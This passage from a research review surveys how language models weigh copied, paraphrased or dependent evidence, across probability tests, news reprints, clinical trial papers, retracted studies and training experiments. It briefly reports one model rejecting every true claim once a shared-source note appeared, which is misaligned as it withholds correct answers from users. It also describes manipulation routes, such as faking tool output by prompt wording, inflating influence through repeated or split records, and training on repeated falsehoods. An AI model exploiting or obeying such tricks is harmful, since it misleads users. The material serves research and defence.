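| | Answers within 0.001 of the exact probability | Weight at dependence 0 | At 0.3 | At 0.6 | At 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact answer | – | 3.0 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
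| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2,974 of 2,976 | 3.0 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 2,975 of 2,976 | 3.0 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1,114 of 2,976 | 3.9 | 2.6 | 2.2 | 2.9 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 599 of 2,972 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

Opus 5.5 and Sol were almost perfect. Haiku overcounted at every level of dependence, and most of all at a dependence of 1, where the second and third reports add no information. With one such source and even prior odds, a weight of 2.9 produces 86% confidence instead of 65%. Luna undercounted the reports, and more than half of its answers repeated the prior probability from the prompt.

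The comparison isn't quite even, because Opus 5.5 and Sol ran with reasoning on, at a low setting, while Haiku and Luna ran with it off. Haiku could still write out its working in the reply. When the researchers told it not to do so in a later run on 998 of the worlds, its exact answers fell from 375 to 75. The differences between the models may therefore reflect how much working they did as well as how well they understood dependence.

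Neither grouping the reports by source nor adding the explanatory note made much difference. Each lowered the mean squared error, averaged over the four models, by at most 0.0017 at any level of dependence. For comparison, Haiku's error on the raw prompt ranged from 0.014 to 0.031.

### Why obeying "count once" could make answers worse

The "count once" instruction had much larger effects. The table shows how often each model gave the answer the rule produces, and the model's paired gain, which is negative where the instruction moved the model away from the exact probability.

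| Model | Matched the rule at dependence 0 | Gain at 0 | Gain at 0.3 | Gain at 0.6 | Gain at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 744 of 744 | −0.044 | −0.023 | −0.012 | 0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 744 of 744 | −0.044 | −0.023 | −0.012 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 727 of 744 | −0.030 | −0.007 | +0.010 | +0.030 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 165 of 744 | +0.014 | +0.002 | +0.005 | +0.003 |

Opus 5.5 and Sol already had the right answers without the instruction, so following it introduced the rule's errors. The rule can reverse a conclusion. Suppose dependence is 0, the prior is even, and each source's first report is 0 while its other two are 1. The exact probability of a 1 is then 78%, but the rule gives 22%. At a dependence of 0, a person who chose the likelier state from either model's answers would be right 7 percentage points less often with the instruction than without it.

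Haiku followed the instruction almost equally reliably with independent and fully dependent reports. Doing so raised its mean squared error from 0.014 to 0.043 when the reports were independent, but lowered it from 0.031 to 0.001 when they were fully dependent, where Haiku had been counting copies as evidence.

Luna improved without really following the rule. In 164 of its 165 matches, the two earliest reports cancelled out, so the rule's answer was the prior probability, which Luna often repeated anyway. Where the rule gave a different answer, Luna matched it in only 1 of 415 worlds. But with the instruction, it repeated the prior less often, and its answers moved in the right direction on average. Its gain was clearly above zero only at a dependence of 0, and even there its answers were worse than those of a model that followed the rule exactly.

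A developer who checked only for compliance would therefore rank the models incorrectly. Shao and colleagues recommend measuring each model's accuracy with and without the instruction before adopting it. Their full set of tests cost between $0.43 and $80 per model. They also point out that a rule to keep the earliest report gives extra power to anyone who controls the order in which reports arrive.

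Telling a model about sources can also make it discount evidence that isn't copied. Shao and colleagues report that in *Copies or Sources?* (Gao and colleagues, 2026), statements about sources weakened the effect of separate documents by 0.04 to 0.12 in log-odds. This reduction is small, since a shift of 0.12 from even odds changes a probability by about 3 percentage points.

In a further test, Shao's team replaced one report with a new report from the same source, an exact copy of an earlier one, or a paraphrase of it. Opus 5.5 and Sol gave the new report the correct extra weight and treated the copy and the paraphrase almost identically. Haiku gave the new report between 1.2 and 2.8 times the correct weight.

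Two older open-weight models overcounted more. At full dependence, Qwen2.5-32B gave three agreeing reports a weight of 3.4 and Gemma-3-27B gave them 5.5, when the correct weight was 1. The "count once" instruction reduced their squared errors in this condition by 0.078 and 0.043, although neither model often gave the rule's exact answer. Both models had instructions not to show reasoning, which may have made their answers worse.

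### The same mistake in people

People also overcount related reports. The economists Benjamin Enke and Florian Zimmermann (2019), whose work Bara cites, call this correlation neglect. In their experiments, participants estimated a number from several computer-generated reports, some of which contained the same signal.

In a simplified version of the task, computer A's signal is 12, and the signals of B, C and D are 4 each. The participant sees A's signal and three reports, each of which averages A's signal with one of the others, so the four numbers are 12, 8, 8 and 8. Their plain average is 9, which gives A's signal too much weight. Someone who works backwards to the original signals gets an average of 6. Participants knew how the computers produced the reports, yet many relied on something close to the plain average, while others corrected for the overlap.

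The psychologists Sami Yousif, Rosie Aboody and Frank Keil (2019), whom Shao and colleagues cite, found a similar effect with written articles and named it the illusion of consensus. Their participants were about as confident in a conclusion when several articles relied on one primary source as when the articles relied on different ones. This was true even when participants had just said that agreement between separate sources was more believable.

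Haiku's answers at full dependence resemble correlation neglect, since a reader who ignores copying would give three copies a weight of 3. Opus 5.5 and Sol showed no sign of it, and Luna instead neglected the reports themselves. Language models therefore do not all overcount copied reports, at least when the prompt explains the dependence. The comparison with people is only approximate, because a model can calculate the exact answer from the stated probabilities, while the readers of the articles had no such figures.

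### Splitting and merging records

Search systems often divide documents into short passages before giving them to a model, so one article can appear in a prompt as several records. *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and Wang, 2026) measured how these divisions affect a model's answer when the words stay the same.

The researchers took four 40-word passages, either from one document or from four separate sources. They gave the model these passages as four records or as one combined record, with the same 160 words in the same order. They then measured the probability of the answer that the passages supported, relative to the opposite answer. The table gives the changes, in percentage points, for 138 questions with web pages as evidence. For comparison, its first column shows the effect of lengthening a single record from 40 to 160 words.

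| Model | More words in one record | One document split into four records | Four sources merged into one record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +14.3 | +25.2 | −24.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | +15.4 | +24.4 | −31.6 |
| Phi-4-mini | +2.9 | +10.3 | −10.1 |
| Mistral-7B | +18.5 | +25.2 | −26.7 |

In all four models, splitting a document into records increased its influence more than adding 120 words to it did. A second set of 66 debate claims gave similar results, except that the extra words had the larger effect in Qwen3-4B. To rule out an effect of headings or prompt length, Liu and colleagues also used prompts that always had six slots and the same total length. In all 16 comparisons, the passages had more influence when spread over four slots than when put in one.

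This is a weakness in the whole system, but not necessarily a reasoning error by the model. Someone who sees four records and doesn't know they come from one document may reasonably take them for four sources. Grouping had little effect in Shao's experiment, where every report carried a source label in both layouts. In Liu's experiment, the boundaries between records were the main clue to how many sources there were. The models in Liu's experiment were also much smaller than Opus 5.5 and Sol.

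The effect was less uniform in a test with 48 pairs of fictional products. One set of records restated a single marketing brief in four genres, and another drew on four separate sources, such as laboratory results and service data. Changing the divisions shifted the choices of all four models, but not all in the same direction, and the order of the records also mattered. The larger effects in the table may therefore not hold for every kind of text.

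Liu and colleagues propose that software group related passages before the model reads them, remove exact copies, and keep passages that add something new. This avoids the main drawback of "count once", which is that it can discard useful information from the same source. But the passages have to be grouped correctly, and the correct grouping depends on the question. Two newspaper articles might quote the same thermometer reading but contain separate interviews, so they should count as one source on the temperature and two on what residents saw.

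### Mistakes the model already tends to make

A report can also be related to the model's own judgement, if the source tends to make the same mistakes as the model. Kawada and Kellis examined this in over ten million trials with 12 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Ministral families. In their main arithmetic test, they first had nine of the models solve each problem many times without help, to find each model's most common wrong answer. They then showed the model either that answer or a different wrong answer, matched to the first for distance from the correct answer and for whether the last digit was correct.

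All nine models were more likely to accept their own common mistake than the matched alternatives. Gemma-4-31B accepted its own mistake 65% of the time and the alternatives 6%. Two Llama models with 70 billion parameters accepted their own mistakes 99% of the time and the alternatives about 65%.

Some of this difference is rational. Under Bayes' rule, a supporting report leaves an initially likely answer more probable than it would leave an initially unlikely one. The danger is that sources may fail in the same way. Suppose a tool is right 80% of the time and returns 137, and the model considers 137 and 127 equally likely. If the tool spreads its errors evenly over 100 wrong answers, it would return 137 by mistake only 0.2% of the time, so the report favours 137 over 127 by 400 to 1. If half of the tool's errors are 137, it would return 137 by mistake 10% of the time, and the report favours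 137 by only 8 to 1.

Tools that are language models may well share such mistakes. Shao and colleagues cite Kim and colleagues (2025), who found that larger and more accurate models made highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

However, the models gave too little weight to their initial preferences. Kawada and Kellis measured how much of a model's initial log-odds remained after it saw an external answer. A Bayesian would keep all of the initial log-odds, a weight of 1, and add the new evidence. The nine models had weights between 0.20 and 0.65. A weight of 0.5 reduces initial odds from 9:1 to 3:1 before the new evidence is added. The models were therefore persuaded too easily in general, and most easily by answers they already found plausible.

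A wrong answer could still help a model that had little chance of solving the problem alone. On the hardest problems, a near miss raised the share of correct answers from 0.4% to 15.6%. On problems a model would otherwise have solved 76% of the time, a near miss lowered the share to 22%.

### Claimed calculators and repeated messages

Kawada and Kellis also varied where the wrong answer seemed to come from. In the arithmetic test, all nine models accepted it more often when it was presented as a tool's output than as a user's statement. The models also gave less weight to their own initial preferences when a tool contradicted them. One small Gemma model ignored those preferences in the tool version but kept 60% of their weight in the user version. Trusting tools more is sensible for arithmetic, but the models didn't do so in every task. Llama-3.3-70B, for example, was less likely to accept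 tool outputs in a task about DNA sequences.

The user's wording affected whether the models accepted a number much more than the name of the tool did. The models accepted a number more often after "my calculator showed" than after "I believe the answer is", with a median difference of about 18 percentage points. A calculator result is better evidence than a guess if the user is telling the truth, but the model can't check whether the user has a calculator. Anyone who can write text into the prompt can therefore make a model more likely to accept a number by claiming it came from a tool. To prevent this, Kawada and Kellis recommend verifying a tool's output outside the prompt, for example with a cryptographic code that a user can't forge.

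In tests on 300 arithmetic problems per model, an exact repeat of a tool's message had little further effect. A second, different message supporting the same answer had an effect, but less than it would have had alone. Kawada and Kellis suggest that the models discounted the first message in the same way as they discounted their own initial preferences. This is a simpler explanation than sensible caution about related sources, which could also look like the cause. Consistent with their explanation, the later of two messages generally had more influence, regardless of which message it was.

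Exact repeats had a weak effect here, but in Schuster's experiment a repeated table moved models by about 30 percentage points. The messages here were single lines about a sum, while Schuster's repeated tables were long and competed with another source. Both experiments used open-weight models, so the difference may come more from the task than from the models.

### Answers that models reject and then use

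The arithmetic models might have accepted wrong answers because they couldn't check them. Kawada and Kellis therefore used logic puzzles, in which a solver has to set each variable to true or false so that every condition in a list holds. Finding a solution is hard, but checking a proposed one only requires going through the conditions.

When the models could write out their working, 11 of the 12 rejected at least 90% of the invalid solutions. But when given the same solutions as suggestions while solving the puzzle, the models used between 93% and 100% of those they had rejected, and Qwen3-32B, which had rejected all the invalid solutions, used all of them.

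Part of this gap may come from how little working the models wrote before answering. When limited to a one-word check, ten of the models did no better than chance at telling valid solutions from invalid ones, so they evidently needed to write out their working. In related science tasks, ten of the models typically wrote at most 33 tokens before answering, although the limit was 4,096. Gemma-4-31B wrote more on problems about electrical circuits and DNA sequences. It accepted wrong answers 93% of the time when it answered briefly, but only 21% of the time in the third of cases with the longest working.

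### Reports without labels

Shao's prompts stated how the reports were related and gave every copy or paraphrase the original's identification number. The near-perfect scores of Opus 5.5 and Sol therefore don't show that these models could have discovered the relations themselves. The exploratory run described dependence only in words. Both models still gave agreeing reports less weight as dependence increased, but again they didn't have to work out which reports were related.

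Studies closer to ordinary use have the same limit if they supply the provenance themselves. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) acknowledges this limit in its tests with duplicated news. Another gap is mistaken labels, which Shao and colleagues list as a subject for future work because a real system may attribute a report to the wrong source.

Bara tested what happens when a system ignores the shared origins of reports. Agents built on a language model read invented documents and reported estimates, and a formula combined the estimates as if they were independent. With one report, the formula's range of uncertainty contained the true value 94% of the time. With 32 reports on the same document, that fell to 26%. The overconfidence disappeared when the reports came from enough separate documents.

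The agents also tended to misread a document in the same way, with a correlation of about 0.72 between their errors. By Clemen and Winkler's formula, 32 such readings reduce reading error only as much as 1.4 independent readings would.

Software that looks for similar wording can't reliably count the separate sources behind a set of reports. Bara tested a program that estimated this number by grouping similar reports. Changing only how the reports presented their content shifted the estimate by 1.4 groups on average. A fourfold change in the real number of sources shifted it by 0.04, too little to distinguish from no change.

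## Tests on real articles and clinical trials

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers wrote the evidence themselves, so they knew how the reports were related. Researchers who use web pages, news stories or medical papers have to work out which documents share an origin, and sometimes they can only estimate this.

### Paraphrased web pages

*Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026) introduced GroupQA, which is built from 1,635 contested yes-or-no questions, such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory. Naphade searched Google for pages on both sides and kept the most relevant paragraph from each, producing 15,058 documents, or about nine per question. The documents carried no web address or date, so models had to judge them by their text.

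In the main experiment, Naphade recorded each model's answer without any documents and then added documents that supported the opposite answer, up to ten. The documents either came from different web pages or were paraphrases of a single page. The table shows how often each model changed its answer, and how many documents this took on average.

| Model | Changed after distinct documents | Distinct documents needed | Changed after paraphrases | Paraphrases needed |
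|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6% | 1.52 | 76.5% | 2.01 |
| Gemini-2.5-FL | 63.7% | 1.44 | 75.6% | 2.24 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.9% | 1.27 | 69.8% | 1.67 |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.3% | 1.34 | 73.7% | 1.95 |

All four models changed their answers more often with paraphrases than with distinct documents, but the changes took more paraphrases on average. This is possible because the averages include only the cases in which the model changed its answer. Suppose a model changes ten answers after one distinct document each. With paraphrases, it changes the same ten answers after one paraphrase each, and two more after seven each. The average rises from 1 to 2, although the paraphrases were at least as persuasive on every question.

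When Llama-3.1-70B was given only one or two documents, distinct documents changed more of its answers than paraphrases did. As the number of documents grew, paraphrases came to change more. Repetition can't explain the difference at one document, because a single paraphrase repeats nothing.

The results therefore show that repeating one argument can change a model's answer, but not that each paraphrase has more effect than a new document. The comparison may also have favoured paraphrases, because each side of a question had fewer than five web documents on average, while Naphade could generate as many paraphrases as the test needed. Some web documents were also poor evidence. One paragraph that counted as evidence against the economic benefits of diamond mining was only a bibliography entry.

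When the prompt already contained one document on each side, the models changed their answers less often. In Llama-3.1-70B, this reduced the effect of paraphrases more than the effect of distinct documents, but in some smaller models paraphrases still had the larger effect. Naphade suggests that search systems should remove duplicates and deliberately retrieve dissenting documents.

Naphade also asked Llama-3.1-70B which document's removal would matter most, then checked by removing each in turn. The model named the right one on 26% of 200 questions. Guessing among nine documents would succeed about 11% of the time, so the model's answers contained some information about its own behaviour, but too little for a user to rely on. The task may have been hard because most documents made little difference. By Naphade's measure, a question's full set of documents shifted this model's probability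 of "yes" by less than one percentage point on average.

### Copies of news stories

Metales and colleagues, in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, measured how common copying is in the news. They used software to search 200,000 English articles, published by 6,877 outlets between 2017 and 2019, for shared five-word sequences. The software linked 18.9% of the articles to a near-copy at another outlet.

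The real share is probably higher. The sample contained only about 28% of the full collection, so the originals or copies of many articles were missing, and the software can't detect rewritten stories. In a check of 150 linked pairs, 27 were false matches that shared only standard text such as a login page or paywall notice. But when the researchers removed such text and ran the software again, the share stayed at 18.9%. Most of the genuine copies were news agency stories (52 pairs), articles shared between newspapers with the same owner (40) or other licensed content (22).

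The researchers then asked four models to judge 80 false claims about invented people, such as that Ta Tasken was born in Lima. Each prompt contained one or more one-sentence reports attributed to invented outlets. Some prompts included a note that all the reports were reprints of a single wire story. The table shows the share of false claims that each model accepted as true.

| Model | One report | Three copies | Three copies with the note | Three differently worded reports |
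|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 74% | 34% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 82% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% | 100% |

The models couldn't have known which claims were false, and they accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates. Believing a single report can be reasonable, since newspapers usually get a birthplace right. The changes in acceptance rates show clearer errors. Reprints add no evidence, but phi4 accepted 82% of the claims after seeing them, even with the note, compared with 21% after one report.

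Gemini 2.5 Pro made the opposite mistake. It accepted 64% of the claims after one report, but none after three reports with the note that they shared a source. It also rejected every true claim about an invented person when the note was present. Metales and colleagues conclude that it treated the note as a warning instead of counting the sources. A system that relied on such notes would block true news agency stories along with some lies.

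The researchers also listed the original source beside each report in a table, without any instruction. This worked better than the note did for Llama 3.2, which accepted 42% of the claims, and for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which accepted 49%. But phi4 still accepted 88%.

Changing the outlets' names affected the two smaller models differently. When all three copies came from one outlet, Llama 3.2 accepted none of the claims and phi4 accepted 62%. Llama 3.2 therefore seems to have responded to the number of outlets, and phi4 to both the number of outlets and the repetition. When the identical reports carried the names of Reuters, AP and BBC News, phi4's acceptance fell from 90% to 55%. This drop could be sensible, since identical wording from rival organisations suggests a common origin.

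Limiting the answers to "true" and "false" doesn't explain the effect of copies. When phi4 could also answer "unsure", it did so for 68% of the claims after one report but only 4% after three copies.

### Filtering copies before a model learns from them

A model that keeps training on the news could store such claims as knowledge. Metales and colleagues simulated this with a small Qwen model that learned from 30 days of invented reports. The reports contained 500 true claims and 171 lies, and in the basic version each lie arrived as one report followed by ten exact copies. The Qwen model trained only on claims that passed a test, which was either a counting rule or the verdict of a second model acting as a judge.

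Rules that counted reports worked badly. One that accepted any claim after three reports let in every copied lie but only a quarter of the true claims, because most true claims had fewer than three reports. Another required two groups of reports that the software had not linked as copies. It still let in 57% of the lies, because a single missed copy counted as a second source. The simulated software caught each copy 92% of the time, so the chance that it missed at least one of ten was 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or about 57%.

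Using a judge but showing it only the earliest report from each group of copies worked better. With phi4 as the judge, the share of copied lies that passed fell from 57% to 33%. The Qwen model then learned 51% of the lies about invented people instead of 83%. Gemini 2.5 Flash improved least as a judge, from 75% to 65%, because one report was usually enough for it to accept a claim. On average across the four judges, filtering lowered the pass rate for true claims by at most 4.2 percentage points.

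This filter failed completely when a language model had reworded the copies, since the software found none of them. The researchers therefore added a test that looks for new details instead of shared wording:

novelty = names, figures and quotations that appear only in the later report ÷ all names, figures and quotations in the later report

If the later report contains ten such details and eight of them also appear in the earlier report, its novelty is 0.2. The program treats a report as a copy if its novelty is below 0.4. It caught 91% of phi4's rewrites and wrongly flagged 1 of 100 pairs of independent reports about the same event.

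The program caught only 17% of the pairs of reports in which journalists had worked from the same source, because journalists usually add their own details. It also compares details without checking what the journalists wrote about them, so it could treat a minister's denial as a copy of an earlier confirmation.

In a final test, Metales and colleagues inserted the claims into 15,084 real and rewritten news articles and ran both detection methods on them. The table shows the share of lies that the judge accepted when it saw all the reports and when it saw only one from each detected group.

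| How the lie spread | phi4, all reports | phi4, one per group | Llama 3.2, all reports | Llama 3.2, one per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact or lightly edited copies | 57% | 9% | 56% | 7% |
| Reworded copies | 67% | 14% | 62% | 9% |
| Reworded copies with invented details | 67% | 34% | 62% | 25% |
| Two sources that coordinated | 62% | 61% | 30% | 30% |

The first row is partly circular because the researchers had found those copies with the same software. The results for reworded copies don't have this problem, but they rely on only 20 sets of rewrites of each kind. The judge read only the outlet's name and the inserted sentence, so the test shows how well the detection works on real articles but not how a judge would respond to reading them.

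Filtering had a drawback here too, because it lowered the share of true claims accepted by 2.4 points with phi4 and by 10 points with Llama 3.2. Repetition had made Llama 3.2 more likely to accept both true and false claims, so removing the copies made it less likely to accept either.

Removing copies doesn't protect against two sources that agree on a lie and then write separate stories. Their reports look like those of two honest witnesses, and the evidence that they colluded is outside the text. Metales and colleagues suggest checking agency credits, who owns each outlet and when each report appeared. These checks could reveal a common owner, but probably not a secret arrangement between outlets with no public connection.

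### Two papers from one clinical trial

Medical researchers often publish several papers about one trial, such as a report of the main results and a later analysis of some of the patients. The later papers can contain new information, but they don't independently confirm the result. The Cochrane Handbook, a guide to reviewing medical research, therefore tells reviewers to link all the papers from one study.

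*Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (Krishna, Harit and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models make this distinction. One case concerns the claim that the drug erenumab makes migraines less frequent. The model starts with the main report of a trial called STRIVE. The possible additions are a later analysis of STRIVE and the main report of a separate trial, ARISE.

In the recognition task, GPT-5.5 saw both additions, ARISE and the later STRIVE analysis, and had to choose the one that provided independent evidence. It chose ARISE in all 10 calls, five with each order of the papers. In separate conversations, it saw only the original report and the later STRIVE analysis, and assessed how well the evidence supported the claim. It marked the later analysis as independent corroboration in all five calls. Two other cases, on asthma and kidney disease, produced the same counts.

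These results resemble the gap between recognition and influence in Zhang and colleagues' invented scenarios, but a difference between the prompts could explain part of them. The recognition prompt defined independent evidence and stated that another paper from the same study doesn't count. The assessment prompt didn't define the term, so GPT-5.5 may have taken "independent corroboration" to mean any other paper that supported the claim. When Krishna and colleagues added the rule to the assessment prompt in the kidney disease case, GPT-5.5 stopped making the mistake, but Qwen3-4B still made it in all five calls.

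The label also doesn't show how much the second paper changed GPT-5.5's confidence. Krishna and colleagues chose not to use the model's numerical support scores as their main measure, because a later paper can justify a higher score by adding relevant detail.

The full test has 14 cases, called clinical families. Five test only whether two papers come from the same trial. Three test only whether evidence applies to the patients in the claim, three test only whether it supports or contradicts the claim, and the other three combine these questions. GPT-5.5 got the six cases on applicability and direction of evidence right. For example, it ignored a favourable trial of the cancer drug olaparib in relapsed patients because the claim was about maintenance after first-line treatment. It also recognised exact repeats of a report, so its mistake was specific to new papers about a trial it had already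 seen.

As a remedy, the researchers labelled each paper with its trial and instructed the models to group papers by trial before combining the evidence. They tested this in two cases, on HIV treatment and lung cancer. GPT-5.5's errors fell from 4 of 5 calls to none in both cases, and it still gave credit to the separate trial every time. Ministral-3-8B's errors fell from 5 to 0 in the lung cancer case, while Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B still made the mistake in every call. Because of the labels, the models didn't have to work out for themselves which papers came from the same trial.

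Krishna and colleagues rejected any answer that broke the required format or misquoted a passage. Of 550 planned calls to each model, they could use all 550 from GPT-5.5 but only between 395 and 480 from each of the smaller models. When they rejected all five of a model's answers to a prompt, the model's error rate on that prompt is unknown. In the HIV case, for instance, Ministral-3-8B produced no usable assessment of the second paper from the same trial, with or without grouping.

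The number of calls also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. GPT-5.5's 15 errors in the first three cases came from only three different prompts. Even if the researchers had chosen those cases at random, a model that made this mistake with half of all trials would have a one-in-eight chance of making it in all three.

### Judging the quality of medical studies

A reader of medical evidence also has to decide how far to trust each study. In *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025) compared 24 models with the experts who write reviews for Cochrane, the organisation behind the handbook. They gave the models the studies behind 100 reviews and asked 284 questions that the reviews had answered. The possible answers were that a treatment made an outcome higher, lower or no different, that its effect was uncertain, or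 that the data were insufficient. DeepSeek V3 did best, matching the reviewers on 62% of the questions.

Polzak and colleagues conclude that the models weren't sceptical enough of weak evidence. The models did worst when the correct answer was that the effect was uncertain, because they tended to choose a more definite answer. They also agreed with the reviewers less often when the reviewers had rated the evidence as less certain. Telling the models to consider each study's design and grade its evidence didn't remove this pattern.

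Another of their results supports that conclusion less strongly. DeepSeek V3 was right 92% of the time when every study pointed to the correct answer by itself, but only 41% of the time when none did. The researchers had used DeepSeek V3 to decide what each study pointed to, so the first group contained only questions it could already answer from any one study. In the second group, a model may have needed to combine several inconclusive trials, which takes statistical skill as well as scepticism. The full text was available for only 114 of the 329 studies, and an abstract may not reveal a flaw in a trial's methods.

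Models have also done poorly when asked directly to classify evidence quality. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering* (2025), GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 both scored below 40%.

A model's activations might contain information about evidence strength that is missing from its answers. In *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, Tayebi Arasteh (2026) gave 22 open-weight models short medical claims and trained probes to predict each claim's evidence grade from the models' activations. The probes' median score was 0.72, where 0.5 is chance, while the grades in the models' answers were at chance level. However, the probes relied largely on wording and didn't generalize to other topics or grading systems.

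The models also had little basis for stating the right grade. About 96% of the graded claims came from one database of trials. Their grades depended on how each trial's risk of bias compared with other trials' in the database, which a reader can't tell from a short claim. So the result is weak evidence that the models knew the grades and failed to report them.

### Retracted papers

Journals retract papers when they discover serious problems after publication. Readers should then give the findings little or no weight, but older copies of a paper contain no sign of its retraction. A model can identify the retraction only from its training data or by looking it up.

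Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, asked three open-weight models without web access about 161 high-profile papers that journals had retracted before October 2023. Depending on the model, they described 82% to 88% of these papers as not retracted. In tests with 34,070 papers that journals had not retracted, the models wrongly reported a retraction in only about 0.1% of usable answers. When the models correctly identified a retracted paper and gave a detailed explanation, the explanation was usually wrong.

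The prompt may have made the models look less knowledgeable than they were, because it told them to answer from the paper's title and abstract. They often replied that the text didn't mention a retraction. Three papers in the larger set had "RETRACTED" in their titles, and when the three models received the full texts, they noticed this in eight of nine cases. Consulting several models would also help less than if their answers were independent. All three missed the same 125 retracted papers and recognised the same 14, whereas independent answers would have produced fewer than one paper recognised by all three.

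Models may not warn users that a paper is unreliable when asked about something other than retraction. In *Does ChatGPT ignore article retractions and other reliability concerns?*, Thelwall, Lehtisaari and Katsirea (2025) had GPT-4o mini assess the quality of 217 retracted or otherwise questionable papers 30 times each. None of its 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or a relevant error.

Web access doesn't guarantee that an AI tool will check whether a paper has been retracted. In *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026) tested nine free AI tools on 15 retracted papers between June and September 2025. For each paper, they asked for an overview of the topic, a list of relevant articles and a summary of the paper, and also asked whether it had been retracted and why. ChatGPT 5 did best, answering all five questions correctly for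 8 of the 15 papers. Three tools designed for researchers didn't do this for any paper. The standard was strict, since one wrong answer counted as a failure, but depending on the tool, between 2 and 8 of the retracted papers also appeared in the overviews and lists without a warning.

A tool can also avoid a retracted paper by failing to find it. *AI misuse of retracted literature* tested three chatbots with questions based on 93 retracted papers about stem cells. ChatGPT-4o relied on retracted work in 74 answers, Grok 3 in 53 and DeepSeek in 1. ChatGPT-4o was also the best at identifying the paper behind a question, so DeepSeek's low figure doesn't show that it recognised the retractions.

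Search software can remove retracted papers before the model sees them. Aaron Tay's *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works?* reports that Scopus AI and Web of Science Research Assistant do this. This filtering doesn't protect people who upload their own documents, because a PDF saved before the retraction may look no different from a sound paper.

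## Studies of training

The models that Thelwall asked about retracted papers had no web access, so they could rely only on what they had learned in training. A careful reader would give a doubtful paper less weight, or revise their beliefs after reading the retraction notice. Whether a model does anything similar depends on what its training rewards.

### Why predicting text need not favour the truth

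Training rewards a language model for predicting text, whether or not the text is accurate. *AI Deception* (2023), a survey of how AI systems mislead people, points out that this goal differs from modelling the world accurately. If many web pages claim that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, a model predicts those pages better if it treats the claim as likely. The model could also learn that the claim is common on some sites and rare in medical textbooks, yet still not prefer the textbooks when a user asks about knuckles.

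Training on prediction could still reward trust in reliable sources indirectly. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, note that a Wikipedia article probably helps to predict more kinds of text than a post on the message board 4chan does. If an encyclopedia correctly gives a politician's birthplace as Lima, interviews and obituaries will mention Lima too, and a model that has stored the fact will predict them better. A false birthplace helps to predict only the texts that repeat it. However, this mechanism favours any claim that agrees with a lot of other text, including a popular myth.

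### Learning which source to trust

Two experiments from 2023 tested this idea with invented sources. In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) trained the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on descriptions of 60 fictional chatbots. Two invented outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews, gave conflicting descriptions of each chatbot. For 40 of the chatbots, the training text also included descriptions with no source. These matched one outlet's account, showing which outlet was right. The researchers then asked the model about the other 20, for which it had seen only the two conflicting reports.

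| How often TechNews was right in training | How often the model gave TechNews's answer |
|---|---|
| 100% | 98% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 50% | 60% |

When one outlet is right 75% of the time and the other 25%, a reader who has to give a single answer should always side with the first. The model came close to this. But it only had to recall a description, and early tests in which it had to act on the description were inconclusive. The experiment also can't show whether the model learned less from BusinessNews, or learned both versions equally well and picked one when asked.

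Krasheninnikov and colleagues separated these possibilities by training in two stages, mainly using the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. In the first stage, they trained it on about 2,000 definitions that linked a made-up alias to a famous person, such as "qwerty xyz Cleopatra". The first word was a random tag that stood for the source. Other training texts contained questions and answers about the aliases, for example that xyz was a queen. Definitions were always consistent with these answers if they had one tag and inconsistent if they had the other.

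In the second stage, the model read definitions of new aliases with the same two tags, but no questions or answers. When the researchers then asked about the new aliases, the model's answers matched the definitions more often when those definitions carried the reliable tag. The second stage did not reward this difference, and the model had learned to predict both kinds of definition equally well. The first stage had therefore changed how much the model relied on later text. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call this implicit meta-learning because ordinary training produced it, without a procedure designed for the purpose.

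The effect was small and first became noticeable in models with a billion parameters. It also appeared in Llama 2 7B and in a tiny model trained from scratch on number puzzles. It vanished when the tags no longer predicted which definitions were right. When the tags predicted this 95% of the time, the model relied more on the source's reputation, as signaled by the tag, than on whether a particular definition fitted the answers it had read.

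Some results are harder to interpret as trust. The effect mostly disappeared when the definition didn't end with the person's name. When asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model also did better on definitions with a new tag than on those with the reliable tag, although a sensible reader would trust an unknown source less than one with a perfect record. The researchers couldn't explain this result.

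The researchers found a partial explanation in how training adjusts the model's parameters. Each text pushes the parameters in some direction, and after the first stage, the push from a definition with the reliable tag was better aligned with the push that would improve answers about the same alias. In the standard set-up, probes trained on the model's activations while it answered questions couldn't predict which tag the alias's definition had carried. This is weak evidence that a source can affect what a model learns without leaving a record that the model could later use to explain or revise the belief.

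### Repetition in continued training

Companies often update a model by training it further on recent text. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) tested how repeated falsehoods affect a model during such an update. They used four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and 52 well-known facts, each paired with a plausible error. For example, they paired the fact that the cheetah is the fastest animal with the claim that the tiger is. The training text consisted only of statements of these facts and errors, written in the style of encyclopedias, news, academic papers, forums and social media.

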